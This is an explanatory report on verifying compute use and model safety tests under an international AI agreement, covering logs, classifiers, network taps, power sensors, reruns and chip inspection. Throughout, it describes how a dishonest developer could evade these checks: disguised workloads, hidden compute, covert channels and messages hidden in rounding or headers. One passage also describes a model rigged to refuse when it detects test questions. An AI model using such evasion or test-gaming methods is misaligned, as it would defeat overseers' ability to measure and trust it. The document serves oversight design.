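**Audited logs.** The system takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and stores their hashes in secure hardware. At an audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots and the code and data that explain how the memory changed from one to the next. A false explanation would have to fit every snapshot. But the auditors see the developer's most valuable secrets, and skilled engineers may need a lot of time to rule out a disguised workload. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the logs sealed unless there is an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or releasing them after a delay. Rival states might accept sealed logs, but probably not routine audits of their newest models.

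**Automatic classification.** A program on the Prover's premises examines clock cycles, power use, memory use and traffic between accelerators, and estimates what kind of job is running. Developers don't have to change their code or show it to anyone. But the program relies on typical patterns, so it will sometimes flag a permitted job or miss a forbidden one. A developer whose permitted job was flagged could build a small, harmless job that gets flagged in the same way, and show the Verifier that job instead of the real one.

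A Prover with a copy of the classifier could also keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but states are good at stealing secrets, and the Prover may refuse to install a program it can't inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping old usage records and re-examining them with each improved classifier. A Prover who fooled one version would still risk being caught by a later one.

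**Declared compute graphs.** A compute graph lists every operation in a job and the data that went into it, so that anyone can trace a result back to its inputs. The developer can declare the whole graph in advance or each operation as it happens. Advance declarations don't work well for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, because the route depends on the text.

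The guarantee processor recomputes a random portion of each result and compares it with the accelerator's answer. The interlock checks the transfers between machines. The guarantee processor then tests the graph against the agreed rule and reports only the conclusion. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be for the Prover to falsify a whole graph if it could falsify the guarantee processor's memory readings but not the network traffic.

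They estimate that an accelerator runs 10 kernels a second, each taking a kilobyte to describe. The 2,900-chip run would produce 29 megabytes of logs a second, or about 250 terabytes in 100 days, which a data centre could easily store. A million accelerators would produce 10 gigabytes a second, too much for each device to keep a copy, so the devices would have to split the analysis. But 10 kernels a second looks low, because Asad and Grunseid counted about 185 commands for a single step of text generation, and a GPU can do many steps a second. The logs could be hundreds of times larger unless the software compressed repeated sequences.

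**Approved frameworks.** Developers can use the hardware only through an agreed software library. The library can leave out functions that a forbidden job would need, or require developers to state the model's size before training starts. This avoids most false alarms, but developers have to rewrite their code and might have to wait for a rival's approval before trying a new technique. Adapting PyTorch, a popular open-source library for AI, would save work, but it wasn't built to resist attack. PAL\*M is close to this approach, since it measures a predefined set of operations.

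| Method | Privacy | Burden on developers | Resistance to false declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited logs | Poor, unless the logs stay sealed | Low during the work, high at an audit | Good if auditors have enough time and skill |
| Automatic classification | Good | Very low | Weak against a Prover who can test disguises |
| Declared compute graph | Good | Moderate, if tools translate existing kernels | Potentially the best, but still a research project |
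| Approved framework | Good | High | Good if nothing can bypass the framework |

Petrie and Aarne think compute graphs declared during the work deserve the most ambitious research. They estimate that the description language and checking system would take about 20 person-years to create, and tools to translate existing kernels another four. Until these exist, an approved framework looks like the better choice for the example agreement's declared training runs, because there would be few of them and a developer that can afford 2,900 chips for 100 days can also afford to adapt its code. Classification could cover the chips' other work, where rewriting every program would be impractical.

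### Counting FLOP across a cluster

Checking a run against the agreement's threshold also requires the run's total FLOP. Each device can estimate its own accelerator's FLOP from performance counters, kernels or power use. Adding up these estimates is hard because accelerators constantly exchange results, and each result depends on work done elsewhere.

Suppose each chip keeps a single running total and attaches it to everything it sends. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. Chip A then counts its own 2,000 operations twice, because B's total already includes them. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each source.

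| Event | Single running total | Log by source |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, which adds up to 3,000 |

When a device with log *L* receives data carrying log *M*, it updates the entry for each source *s* to

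*L*(*s*) = max(*L*(*s*), *M*(*s*)).

The total is the sum of all the entries. Taking the larger value works because a source's count only rises, so the larger value is more recent.

Before a job, the operator turns each accelerator off long enough to clear its memory. The interlock then takes a new session number and sets its count to zero. From then on, it prepends its whole log to any data it sends to another accelerator.

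An accelerator may keep calculating while it sends a long message, which would make the count logged at the front of the message too low. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for work done during transmission and stops the message if the accelerator exceeds it. The resulting error doesn't build up as data passes from chip to chip, because each receiver takes the larger of the two counts instead of adding them.

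Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count. A log with a million sources would take roughly 30 megabytes, and one for the 2,900-chip run only about 81 kilobytes. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a signed copy of the full log goes with it. If someone later combines two models that share part of their history, the Verifier can see the overlap and count the shared part only once.

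The total includes all recorded work that could have influenced the model, even work that made no real difference. It can also miss work whose results the chips never sent. For example, a chip might generate thousands of practice solutions to a maths problem and send only the best, before counting the work on later failures.

### Data from outside the cluster

Every training run needs outside data, and a Prover could hide the results of earlier training in that data, such as a model's weights. The log would start again from zero, even though the new model had benefited from the earlier training. Weights are small enough to hide this way. A model with 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, about a quarter of the size of the Pile, a public training dataset.

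Petrie and Aarne propose recording a hash of all incoming data in the log. An auditor could inspect random samples of a dataset, check where they came from, and sign its hash to confirm that people had produced the data. This is reasonable for books and web pages but would be harder for training data that other AI models had legitimately generated. That data would need its own FLOP log.

Another option is to accept only data that has existed for some time. The Prover could publish the data's hash on a public blockchain, a shared record that is very difficult to alter, and use the data only after a delay. If each run could use up to 10²⁶ FLOP and the delay was three months, a Prover would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP through ten successive runs. A delay of a few seconds might stop separate clusters from secretly training one model together, since they would have to exchange results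 constantly.

Neither method suits live data, such as users' questions. The system could admit small amounts of live data without an explanation, but it would have to keep a running total so that the Prover couldn't bring in a complete model a little at a time.

### Testing a model that neither side can copy

The agreement also requires safety tests, and there has been more practical progress on these. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined ran their pilot in 2024 on an H100 with an AMD processor. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how a researcher wrote the test using fake versions of the model and the questions. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code before the real versions entered the TEE.

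The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. The pilot also revealed the model's architecture to both organisations.

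In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test with real secrets. Evaluators from the research institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

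Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* how each side could also hide parts of its code. The hidden parts may call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. This protects the questions, but it doesn't guarantee honest answers. A Prover could use permitted arithmetic to make a dangerous model refuse whenever a question looked like part of a test. The Verifier would therefore need a certificate that the same hidden code ran in the public service.

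They also argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to break the protection, but the TEE.fail attack needed no help from a manufacturer. In this pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so it had the physical access such an attack requires.

A test result applies only to the files that the Prover uploaded. *PAL\*M* and *Attestable Audits* (2025) offer ways to connect that result to the model in use. *Attestable Audits*, whose prototype ran common tests on Llama 3.1, proposes publishing signed results in a public registry so that users can check whether they are talking to the tested model. But companies often compress a model before releasing it, which changes its hash. With *PAL\*M*, the Prover could produce a signed record of the compression that links the new hash to the old one. The Verifier would still have to decide whether the compressed model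 needed a new test, since compression can change its behaviour.

### A commercial system without test results

Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, combines attestation with measurements from outside the chip. The company claims in *Confidential Computing & TEEs* that customers can verify which code is running, whether safety checks are active and where the computation takes place.

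The first two claims are plausible if the attested software measures the model and the safety checks. The claim about location needs more support, because none of the evidence listed in Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* shows where a chip is. That evidence, which customers can download and check with the chipmaker, consists of the signed report, its certificates, a random number, software hashes and version information.

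Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month plan to test a fuller system on two servers with 16 H100s in total. The operator signs a list of jobs, and a separate computer compares it with attestation reports, power readings and summaries of network traffic. That computer then issues signed receipts, each linked to the one before. A management module gives each server a fixed identity, which auditors can use when checking its location.

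The host, a government-funded research institute, will choose the attacks without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. This is a good arrangement, but the announcement gives only targets, so it doesn't yet support the company's claims. One target is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. If a Prover could exploit an error that large across 100,000 chips, it could hide the work of 10,000, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Lucid says the system is not treaty-grade and that nobody has solved how to scale it to 100,000 accelerators.

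### Disguised models and data

Certificates identify files by their hashes, but the same model can be stored as many different files. In a typical neural network, someone can rearrange the units within a layer, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. The rearranged file has a different hash. A Prover could rearrange a model that had failed its safety tests and declare it as a new one, or describe its weights as measurements for a weather simulation. The certificate would correctly record which bytes the chip had processed, but not that they were the model that had failed.

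Code can also be written to hide its purpose. A program might store the weights in encrypted pieces and decrypt each piece just before using it, or treat part of a supposed dataset as instructions. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem even for a Verifier with trustworthy system software that can read every kernel and all of the chip's memory. The software still has to work out which code is running and where the model and data are. They also call for ways to detect code and data designed to fool checks that rerun a sample of the work.

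A general solution is impossible in theory. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no procedure can determine from the code of every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. Petrie and Aarne aren't sure how much this matters for AI workloads, which mostly consist of a limited set of operations on large tables of numbers. Recording the operations as they happen also avoids the need to predict what a program will do. But a Verifier with a perfect record of the operations might still not know what they were for.

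The Verifier could refuse to accept any large job that the Prover can't explain in an agreed format. This would make workloads harder to disguise, but it would also restrict legitimate research and military work. It would also help if disguises wasted computing power. A disguise that doubled the work would make the 2,900-chip run take 200 days and leave twice as much activity to explain. However, disguising a model by rearranging its units adds almost no work. Petrie and Aarne propose testing automatic checks by building a collection of permitted and forbidden workloads and having a red team try to pass one off as the other.

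## Checking from outside: network taps, sensors and trusted clusters

A workload certificate is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. The Verifier can depend less on the chip by recording the data the chip exchanges with other machines, or the electricity it uses, and comparing the record with the work the Prover has declared. These methods, which Baker and colleagues call off-chip, could work with AI chips already in data centres, including chips that are badly secured.

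A recorded stream of bits or power reading doesn't show which job produced it, so the Verifier usually has to rerun part of the declared job. Because the rerun requires the Prover's model, code and data, it has to take place on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides secure.

### Copying the network traffic

A network tap copies the data on a cable. Data centres carry much of their fast traffic over optical fibre. A simple optical tap joins the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light enters each, and one copy continues to its destination while the other goes to a recording device. This tap has no electronics, so inspectors from both states can check it under a microscope. Unlike flexHEG's interlock, it does no processing, so it doesn't slow the chips. Taps are common in other industries. Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to copy and store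 the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange.

Cankaya would tap the front-end link, which connects a pod (a self-contained group of a few hundred accelerators) to the outside world. This link carries files, users' questions and the model's answers. The links inside the pod carry far more data, most of it intermediate results that mean little on their own.

Training is harder to record. A 2,900-chip run would span many pods, so the Verifier would have to treat the whole training cluster as one pod or tap the fast internal networks too. The engineering company Amodo Design has compared tap technologies and is investigating whether passive splitters work at these networks' speeds of 53 to 112 billion symbols a second. Even if they do, Cankaya expects that recording more than random samples would be impractical. Baker and colleagues add that tapping every exchange between chips would require changes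 to advanced networking hardware, some of which shares a package with the AI chips. The Verifier would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic.

Another option is to limit the traffic instead of reading it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and only enough outside bandwidth for text. Groups training a model together would have to exchange updates to its weights, which would overwhelm that connection. At the rate assumed for the example run, one group alone would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit doesn't require access to anyone's code, but it would also block large declared training runs, so it suits clusters that the Prover says only serve users. New training methods that exchange less data would make it less effective.

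### From a recording to a verdict

In Cankaya's design, the Verifier never receives the recorded traffic:

1. The tap computes a hash of each group of network packets and sends only the hashes to the Verifier.
2. The Prover keeps the traffic and recomputes the hashes from its own copy, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. Later, the Verifier chooses some hashes at random. The Prover loads the matching traffic into the trusted cluster, along with a description of the job.
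4. The cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the job and compares the output with the recording.
5. The cluster releases a short result, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

If the Prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, the description may be false or something may have malfunctioned, and the two sides have to investigate.

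The tap could leak secrets even while sending correct hashes, through the timing of its light pulses or small changes in their wavelength. To remove these signals, the Prover converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back again, and sends it on at times of its own choosing. The Verifier's equipment receives a copy of the converted signal, so the Verifier can confirm that the Prover hasn't altered the hashes.

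As with enclosures, checking 3,000 random records gives about a 95% chance of catching a Prover who has falsified 0.1% of them. At the rate assumed earlier, 0.1% of a year's work by 100,000 chips is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold in the example agreement. But sampling covers only work that left a record.

The Prover might hide messages in the permitted traffic, for example in the headers that direct packets to their destination. Cankaya proposes adding an active warden, a device that rewrites the headers and timing to erase such messages. Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable switch, but nobody has built one with its functions fixed in the circuits, which would be harder to attack. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) combines taps and a warden in one gateway, where mutually untrusted processors check each other's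 hashes. The design still needs engineering tests, and Cankaya says it isn't clear how the gateway could safely raise an alarm when its processors' results differ.

A Prover might also send data around the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks the Verifier could realistically keep such channels below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, moving a 200-gigabyte model would take about 50 years. But the same channel could carry about 20 words a second, enough for one person to use a hidden model.

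Taps also can't show what a machine is storing. Cankaya suggests occasionally filling a server's memory with random data and asking for parts of it back, which leaves no room for a hidden model. The server has to answer too quickly to have fetched the data from another server, which takes one or two microseconds, compared with about 100 nanoseconds to read its own memory. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. Amodo Design has run a first test of this kind of wipe. Cankaya doesn't know of any experiment that has used response times across a network to tell one server's memory from another's.

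### From electricity to a quantity of computing

Sensors can help with compute accounting, subgoal 2A, even where nobody has tapped the internal networks. The Verifier's estimate of how much work a cluster could have done depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. For *N* chips with peak speed *S*, running for time *T* at utilisation *u*, the work is

*W* = *N* × *S* × *T* × *u*.

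The figures in this example are invented.

| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 |
| Peak speed of each chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second |
| Period | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |
| Work at peak speed | 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Verifier's estimate of utilisation | 40% |
| Expected work | 3.46 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Declared work | 3.46 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If the chips really ran at 45% utilization, they did another 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared computation, even though the accounts appear to balance. An error of 11.6 percentage points in the utilization figure would hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. With 100,000 chips, an error of 1.2 points would be enough.

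A power meter might narrow the estimate, since chips use more electricity when they do more work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much a dishonest operator could still hide. They describe a chip's power as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations a second, *r* the energy per operation and *P*₀ the power the chip uses for everything else. The meter shows only *P*, and the Prover can change *r*. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers in the calculation. A hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51.

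A Prover could therefore run its declared work with the cheapest numbers and use the energy it saved for hidden work. The Verifier has to allow for honest work that uses 2.19 picojoules per operation, so each declared operation leaves up to 1.09 picojoules unexplained, enough for about two hidden ones. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the most that could be hidden, as a share of the same capacity, is the smaller of

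2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*).

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about *P*₀, and the 2 is there because an A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where the limit is 1.16. There, the power reading can't rule out that the chip did more hidden operations than it could have done in the declared format running at full speed throughout.

This is an upper limit, and a real Prover might not be able to achieve all the savings at once. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that matched the expected energy use and still hid 41% of capacity. The table applies their results to the invented cluster, counting 8-bit operations the same as any others.

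| Case | Share of capacity | Hidden operations in the invented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from the power reading | 1.16 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Constructed schedule | 0.41 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Upper limit under the tightest restrictions, including reruns of the declared work | 0.059 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |

The tightest restrictions reduce the hidden work in this cluster to about half of the agreement's threshold, but in a cluster ten times the size, it would still be five times the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100 cards with the built-in energy counter and couldn't fix the chip's clock speed, so the figures are only a rough guide for external meters on newer chips. They also assumed that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm.

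### Recognising a job from its current

A sensor can also record how a chip's current varies from moment to moment. Two studies from 2026 used this kind of evidence to teach software to distinguish AI training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a GPU's current and reached 97% accuracy on model families the software hadn't seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of GPU, but with readings from the chips themselves. Both teams then tried to disguise the training. The hardest disguise to detect was a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to 48–88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, though Gargiulo and Kulp raised their rate to at least 98% with an additional test.

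Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the reverse approach and trained software to recognize only declared work and flag everything else. Kimpson put a coil around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, hosted by Amodo Design, and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, serving, training and other work. Kimpson disguised some of the training in five ways, such as alternating it with serving or running both at once.

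The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. In a continuous test, it also caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared serving, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 2,900 chips would produce about 330 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the test included less than half an hour of declared serving.

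The method also depends on an accurate recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out a permitted job, the software usually raises constant alarms when that job runs, so the Verifier would notice the problem. Undeclared work included in the recording is more dangerous because it can be harder to detect. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute recording that set the alarm threshold, the software completely missed one of the disguised runs and raised no extra alarms. It still caught undisguised training more than 99% of the time, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem. The Verifier would have to watch the Prover's chips while making the recording, and later test the software with work that closely resembles permitted jobs.

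An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, not that it trained a model. Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights, tiny by current standards, and didn't test diluted low-rank adaptation or disguises adapted to the detector.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

To check that a declared training run took place, the Verifier could rerun parts of it. This is called partial re-execution, and one version of it is known as proof-of-learning. It relies on checkpoints, saved copies of the weights and the other values needed to resume training. If the Prover saves one every hour, a 100-day run has 2,400 segments. The check could then go as follows:

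1. During the run, the Prover gives the Verifier a hash of each checkpoint and of the data for each hour.
2. When the run is over, the Verifier chooses a few segments at random.
3. For each one, the Prover loads the opening checkpoint, the code and the data into the trusted cluster.
4. The cluster checks the hashes, repeats the hour of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose the chips spent a third of the declared time on something else and the Prover invented the missing checkpoints. If the cluster detects every false segment it reruns, rerunning ten random segments will expose the fraud with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%, using only 0.4% of the computing in the original run. But if the Prover falsified only one hour, perhaps to train on forbidden data, the same check would miss it 99.6% of the time. Partial re-execution is therefore much better for compute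 accounting than for finding a small amount of forbidden training.

The Prover also has to keep the checkpoints. For a 200-gigabyte model, 2,400 copies of the weights alone take up 480 terabytes.

### When a rerun gives different numbers

Rerunning a computation may not give exactly the same result, even if everyone is honest, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then another 0.4, it rounds down each time and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once.

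If the Verifier accepts approximate matches, the Prover can exploit the tolerance, for example by hiding messages in the last digits of the results. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that exact matches are often possible when a model is serving users. With two popular software packages on Nvidia chips, repeated runs gave identical results as long as the chip type, software, model file, division of work between chips and number of requests per batch stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes constantly, so the Prover would have to log one extra number for each step.

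The Verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. It reproduced every bit in tests on parts of a 4-billion-weight model, including one part with 71 million intermediate values.

Random sampling could make this practical. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences of text a day, for a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, would take about three server processors, or 275 for many more and much longer sequences. Imitating the rounding would multiply both figures by at least ten. A specialist interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times the normal computing resources. That figure is for reproducing all of a chip's functions, which is probably a much bigger job than reproducing its rounding, but Cankaya's multiplier is also an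 estimate, not a measurement.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the problem by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The results are identical on different hardware, but the Prover would have to change the software that runs its models.

Cankaya didn't test training, which often uses software components that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can replace them, and some already do to make training more stable. But a single unpredictable component is enough to prevent an exact match, and a routine software update can introduce one.

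Without exact matches, the Verifier has to decide how much difference to accept. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports small errors when a second device repeated segments of a training run, but the errors grew with segment length. Shorter segments would allow a stricter comparison, but the Prover would have to pause to hash its model more often.

Some dishonest workloads would pass even an exact comparison. The Prover could declare a deliberately slow program, secretly run a faster one that produces the same checkpoints, and use the saved time for hidden work. A secret program that is 25% faster would free a fifth of the chips' time. A faster program may add numbers in a different order, which would change the rounding and expose the switch, but some improvements don't affect rounding. Baker and colleagues therefore want a way to calculate the best utilisation that a declared job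 could achieve, which they list as an open problem.

### Building a trusted cluster

Baker and colleagues envisage small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Cankaya goes further and tries to avoid any chip that both sides have to trust. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party would each supply their own computers, with different hardware and software. All three sets would receive the same data, and their outputs would have to match before anything left the room. A flaw in one supplier's machines would not be enough to falsify a result.

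Each party could use fast commercial AI chips without trusting them. A simple computer would give the AI chip the inputs of a job but not the answer the Prover had declared, so the chip would have to do the work to produce a matching answer. The simple computer would then compare the two answers, and its design could be small enough for its owner to check thoroughly.

Cankaya thinks all three sets might fit in three server racks. If each party had one rack of 72 accelerators as fast as the Prover's, repeating one hour of the 2,900-chip run would take about 40 hours, and repeating ten such segments would take about 17 days. That is acceptable for a check after training, but slow if the developer is waiting for permission to release the model. The small cluster would also need enough memory for the model, and would have to combine results in the same order as the 2,900 chips did.

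The cluster would be in the Prover's data centre, so that the Prover's secrets never left the site, but it would not be connected to the other machines there. Both sides would guard it and inspect the equipment. The Verifier's requests would arrive through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. The receiving end would have no laser to send data back, which would make leaks harder. Results would leave the same way as the tap's hashes, with both sides watching and the Prover converting the signal.

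Security has to be much stricter here than around the Prover's ordinary servers, because the Verifier's own computers would be handling the Prover's secrets. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The Verifier could rig its machine to leak one bit by disagreeing with the others and blocking a result, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

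Nuclear inspectors have built similar systems, which analyse secret measurements of a warhead and show only whether it passed. Those systems do a much simpler job than rerunning an AI model. It also isn't clear how the parties would safely install the trusted cluster or supply it with power.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the cluster, which would keep the secrets off the Verifier's machines. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of about 2,000 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. That is far too slow to check every request but might be practical for a sample. However, the proofs use whole numbers, and nobody has yet combined them with an exact imitation of a GPU's rounding.

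### What existing chips cost in precision

Off-chip equipment doesn't require a new generation of AI chips. Designers can also make taps and sensors simple and secure without slowing the AI chips. Cankaya wants a system that operators could install in weeks or months, using parts already on the market, for less than 10% of the cost of the chips and ideally less than 1%. The estimate for the taps assumes that front-end traffic is at most about a hundred times the volume of users' questions and answers, which nobody has confirmed in a large data centre.

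The disadvantage is that the Verifier has to infer what the chips did. Baker and colleagues expect that keeping margins of error small may require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices worldwide. With one sensor per rack, 100,000 chips would need only about 1,400 sensors, but each reading would combine the work of 72 chips, so a hidden job on a few of them would be harder to notice.

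Baker and colleagues think off-chip methods are best suited to the early years of an agreement, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If such improvements cut the computing required to a tenth, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undetected computing could produce a model that once needed 5 × 10²⁵. The two states would then have to improve their measurements to maintain the same protection.

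## Trusting a chip that a rival designed or made

Network taps, guarantee processors and trusted clusters make the Verifier less dependent on the Prover's AI chips, but they also contain chips that someone has to design and manufacture. The Verifier fears that someone might have altered a chip to approve forbidden work. The Prover has to install the chip close to its most valuable secrets, and fears that it will copy them or shut down on command. China has already raised such concerns about Nvidia's chips.

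A hardware trojan is a hidden, harmful change to a chip's circuits. It may create a backdoor, a secret way around the chip's protections. The owner can't remove a trojan with an update, and ordinary tests rarely find one that stays inactive until a trigger arrives. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, trying every possible number at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

### From the design file to the data centre

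Engineers describe a chip's logic in code. Design software turns the code into a layout that gives the position of every transistor and wire. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, uses the layout to produce masks, the patterned plates that project the circuits onto silicon. It then builds the transistors and wiring in layers and cuts the silicon into dies. A packaging plant encloses and tests the dies.

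| Step | Possible change | Evidence that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An engineer, a design tool or a bought-in component adds a backdoor | The backdoor is in the design itself, so the finished chip matches it |
| Transfer to the foundry | Someone swaps parts of the layout file | The file's hash changes, and the chips differ from the original layout |
| Masks | The foundry alters a mask, or makes a second set for a special batch | The mask, if it still exists, and a difference in every chip made with it |
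| Fabrication | The foundry changes the chemistry of some transistors | Very little in ordinary microscope images |
| Packaging and testing | Someone adds a die, or copies the chip's signing key | X-rays may show the die, but copying a key may leave no trace |
| Delivery | Someone opens, replaces or diverts chips | Damaged seals or gaps in the records |

A single person with access to the layout file can alter it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends signed files, strict access controls and a log of every change as steps to take before inspecting finished chips. In the example agreement, engineers from both states could hash the layout together and each keep a copy. This would expose a change made on the way to the foundry, but the foundry could still accept the correct file and manufacture something else.

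A dishonest designer could also understate a chip's speed. Baker and colleagues point out that this would distort compute accounting, because the Verifier would underestimate the capacity of any cluster that used the chip. The Verifier could catch large understatements by comparing a new chip with known ones.

### What open designs cover

A backdoor in the original design is visible only to someone who can read the design. Most AI chip designs are secret, but open designs exist for the root of trust, the small part of a chip that starts it securely and protects its keys.

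The best known is OpenTitan, which Google founded in 2018 and transferred a year later to lowRISC, a British non-profit company, according to OpenNET's *В Chromebook началась интеграция открытых чипов OpenTitan*. The design includes a small processor called Ibex, encryption circuits, a random number generator, a key manager and protected storage. OpenTitan (2026) counts 445,000 lines of hardware code and more than 250 contributors, and reports that manufacturers already use both main designs in commercial products. Earl Grey is a separate security chip, found in some Chromebooks, and Darjeeling is a block that goes inside server chips.

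Google also planned to use OpenTitan in its data centres in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow?*, but the installation was not confirmed. TechRadar adds that nobody had independently verified the chip's performance and reliability.

Caliptra is an open specification for a root of trust inside data-centre chips, and it reuses parts of OpenTitan. Commercial suppliers have started to support it. For example, Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs* announces a Rambus product for data-centre and AI chips. But a company can support an open specification without publishing all of its circuits, so the Verifier would need to know which parts it could inspect.

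Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor to recheck an accelerator's calculations, but OpenTitan's Ibex core is far too small for that. OpenTitan could start such a processor and protect its signing key, but engineers would still have to design and audit the part that examines AI work. The project's own plans focus on other needs. In July, OpenTitan (2026) announced a second version of Earl Grey with stronger protection against memory errors and future quantum computers. In August, OpenTitan (2026) announced Peppermint, a smaller design for wearables and similar devices, with verification due to finish in the first half of 2027.

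Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a chip uses it. Baker and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could include an open root of trust as a decoy while other circuits controlled the chip. The Verifier would have to examine how the root of trust connects to the rest of the chip. Similarly, if firmware reports its own hash, a malicious version can report the hash of a legitimate one. To rule this out, inspectors may have to read the first start-up code directly from images of the memory that stores it.

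### Comparing a chip with its layout

Inspectors can check a finished chip by grinding it down from the back, photographing the exposed circuits with a scanning electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample of the chips.

Much of a chip's logic consists of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. A foundry's library has hundreds of types. In a 2023 experiment, Puschner and colleagues photographed four chips from different manufacturing generations and changed six cells in each chip's layout file so that it no longer matched the chip. Dorschel and colleagues later tested a new detection method on the same pictures.

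Their method uses vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots. They combined 50 examples of each cell type into a standard pattern, then scored the similarity between two patterns as

*S* = matching vias / all vias.

If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75. The software flags a cell if its dots fit another type clearly better than the type named in the layout. The table compares the results. Smaller process sizes mean newer, denser chips.

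| Process size | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found with the new method | False alarms with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nanometres | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method raised too many false alarms at 65 nanometres because it mistook bright specks in the photographs for vias. Using both methods together would help, since they tend to fail on different kinds of image.

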